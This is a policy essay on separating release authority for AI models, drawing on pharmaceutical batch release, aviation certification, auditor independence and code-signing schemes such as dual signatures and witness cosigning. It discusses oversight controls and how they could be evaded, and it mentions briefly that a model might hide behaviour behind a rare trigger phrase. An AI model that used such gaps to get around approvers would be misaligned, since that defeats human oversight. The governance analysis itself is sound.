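In 2021, eleven laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine and about 3,600 batches of other vaccines. The law allows 60 days per batch, but Milne and colleagues report that the laboratories normally take one to seven working days after receiving the manufacturer's completed results. They do this by testing samples while the manufacturer is still running its own tests. The first batch of the Pfizer vaccine got its certificate on 22 December 2020, one day after the EU authorised the vaccine. The replacement directive will set a limit of 30 days, which laboratories can extend to 60 if necessary.

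The wait is short because laboratories learn a new product's test methods while the regulator is still assessing the product, which normally takes them a year to eighteen months. An AI approver could prepare in the same way while a model is in training, but only if the developer gives it early access and the tests suit the finished model.

Rejections seem to be rare. Kretzschmar and colleagues found that official laboratories had stopped 13 substandard batches of influenza vaccine from 2006 to 2016, a little more than one a year. This shows that independent tests sometimes stop batches that would otherwise have reached patients. We can't calculate a rejection rate without knowing how many batches were tested. The count also doesn't show how many people the bad batches would have harmed, or how many more the manufacturers would have submitted if nobody had been checking.

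| Design | Who decides | Who employs them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Qualified Person | A named expert with prescribed qualifications | May be the manufacturer | Production records and the manufacturer's test results |
| US quality control unit | A department with written authority | The manufacturer | Production records and the manufacturer's test results |
| Official batch release | A government laboratory | The state | Its own tests and the manufacturer's results |

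Of these designs, official batch release comes closest to giving the second approver evidence not selected by the developer. It is also the most expensive, and governments reserve it for products whose variation particularly worries them.

### Conformity is not safety

In the batch certificate, the Qualified Person certifies that manufacturing complied with good practice and the marketing authorisation, not that the medicine is safe. Official laboratories have the same narrow aim. *Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen* (Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues, 2022), an article on German vaccine testing, describes this aim as showing that each batch meets the quality criteria in the authorisation.

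A medicine's conformity to its specification is good evidence of safety, because the specification describes a product that volunteers took in clinical trials and a regulator approved after weighing its benefits against its side effects. A tablet that meets the specification should be close enough to the trial tablets to act in the same way. The regulator has already made the hard judgement about safety, so the Qualified Person only has to check that the factory has made the same product again.

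A regulator could set a specification of this kind for the sepsis model, requiring it to miss no more than 30 of 300 sepsis cases among dialysis patients, using records the developer has never seen. A version with a true miss rate of 14% would pass about one time in forty. A version with a true miss rate of 8% would fail about one time in eleven, so the test would also cause some needless delays. The medical safety officer could apply the test without deciding whether seven missed cases in fifty are acceptable, because the regulator would have decided that when it set the limit, after weighing missed infections against false alarms.

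Frontier models mostly lack such a specification. For example, there is no agreed limit on how much a model can help with a cyberattack and still count as safe. A signatory could certify that a model meets the developer's own safety framework, but the developer would then have set the standard for its own model. Otherwise the signatory has to judge safety afresh for each release. This is closer to the work of the regulator that grants the marketing authorisation than to that of a Qualified Person. The regulator has a large staff and usually takes a year or more.

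### Copies and new versions

A factory can't make two identical batches of a medicine, and it can't test every tablet because many tests destroy the sample. Someone therefore has to check each batch and infer the quality of the untested tablets.

The main reason for checking every batch of a vaccine is that batches vary, which hardly applies to copies of a model. Copies of a model's weights are identical, and a computer can confirm this in seconds. If the sepsis company tests one copy properly, it doesn't need a new safety judgement for each of the forty hospitals. The approval should still cover more than the weights, because the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or without a safety filter.

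A retrained model is more like a changed medicine. Similarly, Rose and colleagues argue that updating a COVID-19 vaccine for a new variant in essence creates a new vaccine, whose properties may differ, however subtly. Regulators have procedures for influenza vaccines, which also change regularly. A change control plan could do something similar for AI by specifying in advance which changes need a new approval.

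The analogy therefore fails where an AI approver would be most useful, which is in reviewing new versions. A Qualified Person routinely certifies new batches of an approved product, but copying software is almost trivial, so an AI signatory would mostly review changes. For a comparable change to a medicine, a Qualified Person would often have to wait for the regulator's approval.

### What an AI company could borrow

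An AI company can copy the release procedure more easily than the Qualified Person's judgement. The sepsis company could store each retrained version where the hospitals' server cannot load it, and move it only after the medical safety officer has signed. This quarantine would have kept the Friday update off the server over the weekend, even if the officer had been on holiday. It would also have delayed a good update while the officer was away, so the company would need a deputy with the same authority.

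A register would help the company learn from its mistakes. Each entry could record the exact version, the test results, any unexplained change from the previous version, and the officer's reasons. Unlike the polio vaccine manufacturers in 1955, the company should also record versions that failed, because a pass is less convincing after five failed attempts.

Naming one signatory makes it clear who must open the dialysis file, but it can also make that person a scapegoat, especially if the company expects them to guarantee safety that nobody knows how to measure. A certificate would be more honest if it stated which tests the officer had seen and which risks remained untested. AI has no equivalent of the Qualified Person's prescribed degree and two years of laboratory experience, so a law would have to define who is competent to sign.

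Legal protection for an AI release officer should probably go further than the European directive does for a Qualified Person. A manufacturer that replaces its Qualified Person still needs someone with the prescribed qualifications, who must apply the same specification and faces the same sanctions. An AI company could more easily find a replacement who interprets ambiguous results generously. It would help to ban companies from dismissing or penalising an officer for refusing a release in good faith, and to require that each refusal be reported to a regulator.

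Most published proposals for AI give the release decision to a licensing agency or to company leadership, rather than to a personally qualified expert. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. But release would not have required a separate expert's consent, and an executive at that level has as much reason as anyone to want the product to ship.

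## How independent must the approver be?

A Qualified Person may work for the manufacturer whose batches they certify, and European law places a personal legal duty on them to offset this dependence. An approver can therefore be independent in some respects and dependent in others. To judge an approver's independence, an outsider needs to know who appoints, dismisses and pays them, whom they report to, whose evidence they use, and who can overrule them.

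A separate reporting line does not by itself make an approver independent. Suppose the sepsis company appoints its medical safety officer and calls her independent because she does not report to the team leader. The chief executive hired her, can dismiss her, and can install a new version over her objection. Her bonus depends on sales, and she reads the test results that the team sends her. An outsider could learn most of this from her contract and the company's rules, but would have to check which files she opened to find out whose evidence she uses.

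### Grades that rise with the possible harm

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant, requires someone to assess whether a system is safe enough. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls, quotes the rule that this must happen "before the hazards are introduced". The standard divides the assessor's independence into grades. An independent person had no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is also separate in its management and resources.

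The standard bases the minimum grade for the overall safety plan on how many people a failure could hurt, and the minimum grade for the safety system itself on its safety integrity level (SIL), which defines how reliable the system has to be. An emergency shutdown at level 1 may fail almost one time in ten when a plant needs it, but at level 4 it must fail less than one time in ten thousand.

| Possible consequence | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
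|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation |

Where the table gives two grades, the stricter one suits designs that are complex, novel or new to the company. The grades weren't written for AI models, but they are easy to apply to them. A sepsis model used in forty hospitals could miss infections in several patients who then die, so the company would need at least a separate department to approve its release, and probably an outside organisation for the first retrained version. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs in the last row.

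An assessor who meets these grades can still depend partly on the developer. According to Omron's summary for its customers, a note in the standard allows a company to use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. The standard also lets the developer pay the assessor. Intertek (2026), a commercial certifier, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above. The assessor only recommends accepting or rejecting the system, which is weaker than holding release authority.

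### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of every new American airliner, but it lets large manufacturers do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees are authorised to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how this worked for an airliner that crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

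Under an older system, the FAA appointed the company engineers who signed on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed and managed these engineers, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. Boeing paid the engineers under both systems, so the change was in who appointed them and whom they could talk to. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the older one feared for their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would have, and that this check was gone.

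Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but people who know how to report it may still be afraid to.

Both crashes involved MCAS, new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In 2013 a Boeing representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because staff feared that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyer later replied that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments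 of MCAS until after the first crash. It also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure its representatives were adequately independent. World of Aviation quotes the audit's finding that some engineers had worked on a design and then approved it for FAA, which would not meet even the lowest grade of independence in IEC 61508.

Boeing also agreed to a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure on representatives. That amount is trivial for a company of Boeing's size, although Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that a 2020 law allows larger penalties.

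The FAA's own staff might not have caught the fault in MCAS. Delegation had also coexisted with an excellent safety record. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and American airlines had a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The House investigators think this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. It is at least a reason to doubt that disaster always follows when a developer employs its own approver.

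After the crashes, the FAA took back a narrower power from Boeing, that of issuing airworthiness certificates. Each certificate covers one finished aircraft, not the design (Airways), so it resembles a Qualified Person's batch certificate. The FAA withdrew the power for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, the latter because of poor production quality (FlightGlobal). It let Boeing issue some certificates again from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA reported that inspections had found comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

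Having FAA and Boeing's staff approve aircraft in alternating weeks is a clever way to test an inside approver, and an AI regulator could copy it for routine updates. However, Boeing's staff knew that FAA was watching and may become less strict now that the comparison is over. The test also concerned whether each aircraft matched the approved design, so it would not have caught the problem with MCAS, which was part of that design.

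### What NASA built after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive its own technical requirements. Earlier flights had lost foam and returned safely, so the programme had come to treat foam loss as acceptable.

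The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its engineers would have independent funding, a separate reporting line and the power to refuse waivers, but they would remain inside the agency, where they could still learn how the shuttle worked.

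In 2005, NASA gave selected engineers written warrants under its chief engineer. The next year it replaced these with separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health, which it still uses. These chains run alongside the programmes, and the programmes do not control the chains' funding. A manager who wants to waive a requirement or accept a safety risk needs the agreement of the relevant authority. If they disagree, either side can take the dispute up its own chain, and NASA's administrator makes the final decision.

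The administrator, Michael Griffin, used that power in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery that July, because foam might still break off some parts of the fuel tank. Griffin decided to go ahead. Both men accepted this, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe landing does not show that Griffin was right. The objections were on record before the launch, and everyone knew who had overruled them.

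### A certifier who saw only the paperwork

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Under EU law, a manufacturer of such devices chooses and pays the private certifier, called a notified body, that checks it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

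TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors reviewed the quality system but did not test any implants or check the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. Inspectors from the French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

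TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that a device did not comply. A French appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud directly because it announced its visits and relied on papers. Its fee may have contributed, since a certifier that annoys its clients will lose them, but a certifier paid by the state would probably have missed the fraud too if it had used the same methods. EU rules now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples, though manufacturers have also had to wait longer for certificates. An AI approver would be in TÜV Rheinland's position if the developer knew in advance which tests the approver would run,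 or could submit one version for testing and release another.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The cases above cannot show how much each kind of dependence matters, since nobody knows what a different approver would have done. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit from a private firm that they chose and paid.

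The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

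About half of the experiment's 473 factories, picked at random, entered a new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

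Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. This also suggests that the false reports were mostly deliberate, whereas the research on conflicts of interest described earlier concerns people who believe their own biased judgements. Random assignment and pooled pay should help with an AI auditor who knowingly softens a report to keep a client, but they may do less for one who honestly misreads seven missed cases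 as noise.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest factories responded most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less where nobody acted on them.

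The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes also support each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone checks the readings. Assigning auditors is not enough either, because an auditor whose readings nobody checks can collect the fee without visiting the factory.

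Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

Back-checks would have to be more frequent for AI. The colleges in Gujarat repeated 20% of readings. If they picked readings independently, an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. At the same rate, an auditor who reviews two frontier models a year and falsifies both reports would face only a 36% chance of a back-check. With so few releases, it would make more sense to repeat some tests from every audit.

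### Outsiders can be ignorant, and friendly

An independent approver may know less about the system than its developer does, and may end up serving the developer anyway. FAA's oversight of Boeing shows both problems. When an international panel reviewed the FAA office responsible for it in 2019, only 24 of the 45 staff were engineers, six of them senior. In a survey of FAA's safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which FAA's side had toy weapons. Another said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Of the respondents in the certification service, 56% thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff answered the survey and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) gives the committee's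 finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest.

Moving the decision to a government office is not enough, as the objection says, but the FAA was ignorant partly because of the delegation. The 2019 panel thought the FAA's engineers may have lacked insight into the 737 MAX because they had been so little involved, and Boeing's procedures limited what its representatives could discuss with them. An agency that does some of the technical work itself can keep enough knowledge to ask good questions. Official vaccine laboratories do this by learning a product's test methods before the first batch arrives.

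It is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them. According to Brundage and colleagues, many experts own shares in frontier developers, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Experts also go to work for developers. Of those who worked on Ziosi's Carnegie report about checking companies' claims under California's AI law, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

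The organisation behind much of the recent work on auditors' independence itself has ties to the AI industry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to argue that AI companies should not assess their own work (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that wants to make outside auditing "effective and universal". The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These ties show how hard it would be to staff an auditing profession with people who have no connection to the industry, but they don't discredit AVERI's proposals.

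Brundage and colleagues apply the strictest rules to the lead auditor, who should own no shares in the company under audit. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should also face a waiting period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who has just left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such ties. The risk is that the lead auditor leads in name only while others do the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

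### Who could approve an AI release?

The table shows how independent five possible approvers would be if nobody took special measures.

| Approver | Who appoints it and hears its reports | Who pays | Whose evidence it uses | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal officer | Chief executive | Developer | The developer's tests | Chief executive |
| Board committee | Full board | Developer | Management's reports | Full board |
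| Paid auditor | Developer | Developer | Its own tests, with whatever access the developer grants | Developer |
| Industry body | Member companies | Member companies | Auditors' or its own tests | Member companies |
| State agency | Government | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Its own tests, if the law gives it access | Ministers or courts |

An internal officer is in theory the weakest of these options, but companies can strengthen the role cheaply. The sepsis company's board could appoint the medical safety officer, set her pay independently of sales, and give her a budget for tests at other hospitals. If the board alone could overrule her, and only in writing, she would have much of what NASA gave its technical authorities. That might be enough for a specialised model whose failures people can count. But Brundage and colleagues judge that internal auditors are not independent enough on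 their own to give credible assurance about frontier models.

A board committee, such as OpenAI's safety committee, can say no to the chief executive. But directors are usually part-time and see what management chooses to show them, and most have a duty to the company's owners. Ed Pierson, a former Boeing manager, wrote to every member of Boeing's board in February 2019 about safety problems at the factory that built the 737 MAX. He says none replied. The second 737 MAX crash came less than three weeks after he wrote. House investigators found no evidence that the problems he described caused either crash. Still, the case suggests that a committee needs its own technical staff and a duty to answer warnings from below.

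An auditor paid by the developer brings outside expertise, but would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee should not depend on the result, but that this won't be enough, since an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in more work. They would also limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, which other professions often cap at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. An auditor would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers. They concede that the limit might have to be higher for AI, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit.

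An industry body could run a pool like Gujarat's. Every developer would pay in, and the body would assign auditors at random and arrange the back-checks. Random assignment does little if there are only two or three qualified auditors, but a developer at least couldn't dismiss the one it got. However, the developers would control the body's budget and choose its leaders, so they could be lenient to each other. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer modelled on the one that American accountants have had since the Enron scandal. The overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

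A state agency is the only one of the five that the developer neither appoints nor pays. It can also demand access by law, while the others mostly have to ask. But it depends on the government, which could use approval against companies it dislikes. The agency's judgement may also go unchecked. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. Those centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be less clearly independent of the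 government than of the developers.

For frontier models, dividing the work would probably be best. A public body could collect fees from all developers, assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests, and a named official could then decide on the release. The developer would set out what it knows about the model in a safety case, but would have no say in who read it. This arrangement would also need an appeals process, because approvers make mistakes and a wrong refusal can keep a useful system from people who need it. Whoever hears the appeal should have to publish the approver's objection and the reasons for overruling it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

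## How can a signature stop an unapproved model from running?

If the medical safety officer at the sepsis company rejects a new version, an engineer who misses her email can still load it onto the hospitals' server. Code signing can prevent this by attaching a cryptographic signature to software. Before running the software, a machine can use the signature to check who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. Phones and games consoles already use code signing to block software from unknown sources.

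### How code signing works

First, a program calculates a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that depends on the file's entire contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash regardless of the file's size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The signer then uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature from the hash. Before running the file, the machine calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the signer's public key, which anyone may know because it cannot be used to make signatures. If someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the machine does not load the file.

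A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signing tool that writes a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature protects all the listed files but no others.

### Two signatures on one model

Ordinary code signing requires only the developer's signature, so it does not separate release authority from the developer. A two-key design also requires the approver's. At the sepsis company it could work like this:

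1. The team finishes training, freezes the files, and signs the manifest with the developer's key.
2. The medical safety officer copies the frozen files to her own test machine, calculates the hashes herself, and compares them with the manifest.
3. She tests that copy. If she approves it, she signs the same manifest with a key that the team cannot use.
4. The hospitals' server loads the model only if both signatures are valid and the hashes match the files on its disk.

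The design depends on the second step, which is easy to skip. If the officer signs a hash that the team sent her, she has no proof that it belongs to the model she tested. If she tests the model over the internet, she cannot tell which weights produced the answers, so a dishonest company could have her test one version and then release another. An approver therefore needs either a copy of the model's files, which is a security risk, or a test machine that reliably reports what it has loaded.

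Software engineers have already worked out much of this design. *Multi-role delegations* (Kuppusamy, Awwad and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rule requiring both a project's release engineers and its quality assurance staff to sign the same hash. The rule extended The Update Framework, a widely used specification for software updates. The framework already allowed any one of several teams to vouch for a file (a polyarchy, in Sah and Stiglitz's terms), but it could not require separate teams to agree (a hierarchy).

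One example in the proposal requires signatures from any two of three teams: release engineering, quality assurance and automated testing. An AI company should not copy this, because if two of the teams belong to the developer, they can release a model without the third team's signature. The approver's signature has to be compulsory, however many other people sign.

### What the signature has to cover

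The manifest has to list more than the weights. The table shows what a developer could change without a new approval if the manifest left out an item.

| Missing from the manifest | What could change without approval |
|---|---|
| Weights | The team could retrain the model on new records |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request | The team could tell the model to report only the clearest sepsis cases, so that it misses more infections |
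| Safety filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers | A frontier developer could switch off the filter for questions about biological weapons |
| Tool permissions, the list of actions that a model may take in other systems | A model that could only alert a nurse could start ordering antibiotics |
| Settings and serving software | The team could raise the score that triggers an alert, or run a cheaper, less precise copy of the weights |

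A common format for signing models already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into pieces for the model. It does not mention system prompts, safety filters or tool permissions, though a developer could store these as files and add them to the manifest. The format also reserves space for extra notes, where an approver might eventually record which tests it ran. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs or verifies a model with a single command. Adding a second signature therefore takes fairly little technical work.

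Some inputs, such as the patient records that the sepsis model reads, cannot go on the list because they change constantly. The approver can sign the rules for handling these inputs, but not their contents. A complete manifest is also inconvenient. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the prompt's hash, so the officer would have to sign again unless she had already agreed to let the team make such corrections alone.

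### Keys that can do only one job

The Update Framework is a way to make such agreements and to limit the damage from a stolen key. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research that found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The framework divides signing among four roles. The root role decides whose keys count for the other roles and how many signatures each role needs. The targets role signs the list of files that machines may install. The snapshot role records which lists belong together, so that an attacker cannot combine new weights with last year's safety filter. The timestamp role regularly signs a statement of what is current.

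A program uses the timestamp key automatically, so the key must stay on a connected computer, where hackers might reach it. Hackers could do little with this key, because the specification forbids using such online keys to decide which files a machine will trust. The root keys should stay offline, for example on a device in a safe.

The root keys matter most for separating release authority, because whoever controls them can replace the approver's key. If the sepsis company's chief executive holds them all, he can appoint a more agreeable approver in a few minutes. Suppose instead that the company holds two of five root keys, the approver holds two and an association of hospitals holds one. If any change needs four signatures, neither the company nor the approver can replace the other's key, even with the association's help. But if the approver lost both its root keys, nobody could make any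 further changes. The Update Framework also warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers steal enough root keys to authorize changes themselves.

The approver can also split its signing power among several people. Suppose the medical safety officer and two deputies each hold a key, and a release needs signatures from any two of them. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two are stolen that year is about 0.03%. Releases can also continue when one of the three is away. Companies can already buy this kind of control. *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, a manual page for a commercial update service, gives a default of two signatures for software going to customers and one for automated test builds.

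A role can delegate part of its power to someone else. For example, the officer could let the team sign changes to the wording of alerts, but not changes to the weights or the safety filters. She could revoke this permission at any time by signing a new list that omits it.

Each signed list also has an expiry date. Without one, an attacker could keep sending the server an old list that still includes a version the officer has withdrawn. An expired list is a sign that something is wrong, but the company still has to decide what to do with the model already running. Switching off sepsis alerts because a signature has expired could kill someone. A sensible rule might block new versions at once, keep the current one running for a few days, and alert the staff.

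### How cars check two lists

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which receive updates over the air and whose software can also kill people. Carmakers want to choose software for each car on demand, which requires keys on a connected computer, but they also want the safety of offline keys. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced them to choose between the two.

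Uptane uses two repositories of signed information. People control the image repository, which lists all the approved software and changes fairly rarely. An automated service, the director repository, lists what each car should install now. The car's main computer compares the two lists and installs a file only if its length and hash match in both. A hacker who took over the director could therefore send a car the wrong approved software, but could not add malware. Smaller computers in the car may check only the director's list if they are too weak to check both.

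The car needs a record of which keys to trust before its first download, so the carmaker or its supplier installs this record when it makes or fits each computer. The hospitals' server would need a similar record before its own first download.

The sepsis company could divide the work the same way. The officer would sign the catalogue of approved versions with an offline key, and an automated service would choose which approved version each hospital ran. If nurses reported a problem at midnight, an engineer could restore an earlier approved version without waking the officer.

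Protection against old software complicates this. An attacker may want to reinstall a version with a known flaw, which still carries valid signatures. Uptane therefore recommends numbering releases, and cars reject any release numbered lower than the one they have. To prepare for an emergency, the officer could sign the old model again when she approves the new one, giving the old model the higher number. The automated service would offer it only if the new version failed.

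### Valid signatures on malicious software

Uptane is not designed to detect malware in a package signed by the right people. The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, showed how serious this limit is. Many large organisations used the company's Orion software to manage their networks. Hackers planted a program on the system that built Orion, and the program inserted malicious code during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. As many as 18,000 customers installed it, including parts of the US government. The signature check passed on their computers because the update did come from SolarWinds.

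A second signature would have helped only if the second signer had found the malicious code, which stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. A model's bad behaviour can also stay hidden, for example if it appears only when the input contains a rare phrase. An approver who never tries that phrase will probably sign the model.

Attackers again produced valid records for malicious software in May 2026, when they targeted TanStack, a set of free programming tools. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how people build software, explains that they took a temporary credential from the memory of a machine preparing a release. They then published 84 malicious packages with valid certificates of origin. The certificates correctly named the source repository and the build process, but they offered no protection because customers also needed to know whether the packages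 were safe.

### When someone steals a key

Attackers sometimes steal signing keys. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes how hackers stole the master keys of companies that vouch for websites' identities, including DigiNotar, and used that access to impersonate popular sites. After the DigiNotar theft in 2011, browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, and it soon went bankrupt. A stolen key keeps producing valid signatures until the machines that check them are updated to reject it.

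Rejecting a key is difficult because it also blocks the good software that its owner signed. OpenAI faced this problem twice in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on 31 March, the automated process that signed its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. This happened partly because the process fetched a tool by a label that could point to different versions, instead of by a fixed hash. The process had access to the certificate that identifies genuine OpenAI apps. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but decided to replace it anyway.

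OpenAI delayed cancelling the old certificate to give users 30 days to update, because cancelling it at once might have made Macs block new downloads of its genuine apps. In the meantime, it relied on a second check called notarisation, in which Apple must clear an app before Macs will run it by default. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarise any new app signed with the old certificate.

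Weeks later, the TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that also contained signing certificates. The company found no misuse, but it had to replace its certificates again and planned to revoke the Mac certificate on 12 June. It had been introducing stronger protections since the first incident, but the two devices did not have them yet.

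An approver of AI models needs a plan for a stolen signing key. If someone steals the medical safety officer's key, the server should reject any signature made with it after the theft but keep running the model she approved last month. She could keep a spare key offline and use it to sign the current version again. Her key and the developer's should not be stored in the same automated system, since a single break-in could then expose both.

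### Witnesses who see every release

A developer and an approver could still secretly agree to sign a special version for one customer. They might do this under pressure. Syta and colleagues worry that a government could force a software company to send a compromised update to particular people. One remedy is a public log where anyone can see the hash of every signed release. But users' machines often check such logs only after running a release, and malicious software may have disabled the check by then.

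Syta and colleagues propose having independent witnesses sign each release before machines accept it. In their tests, about 8,000 witnesses signed a statement together in roughly two seconds. The system combined their signatures into a single signature of around 100 bytes, which a machine can check without contacting anyone. The witnesses make sure that no release stays secret. They can also check simple things, such as whether a company has issued two different files under the same version number, but they do not judge whether a release is good.

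This would suit AI models because witnesses need only the hash, which does not reveal the weights. The forty hospitals could each run a witness for the sepsis model, so that the company could not give one a different version without the others finding out. Witnesses for a frontier model might include universities, foreign regulators and rival developers.

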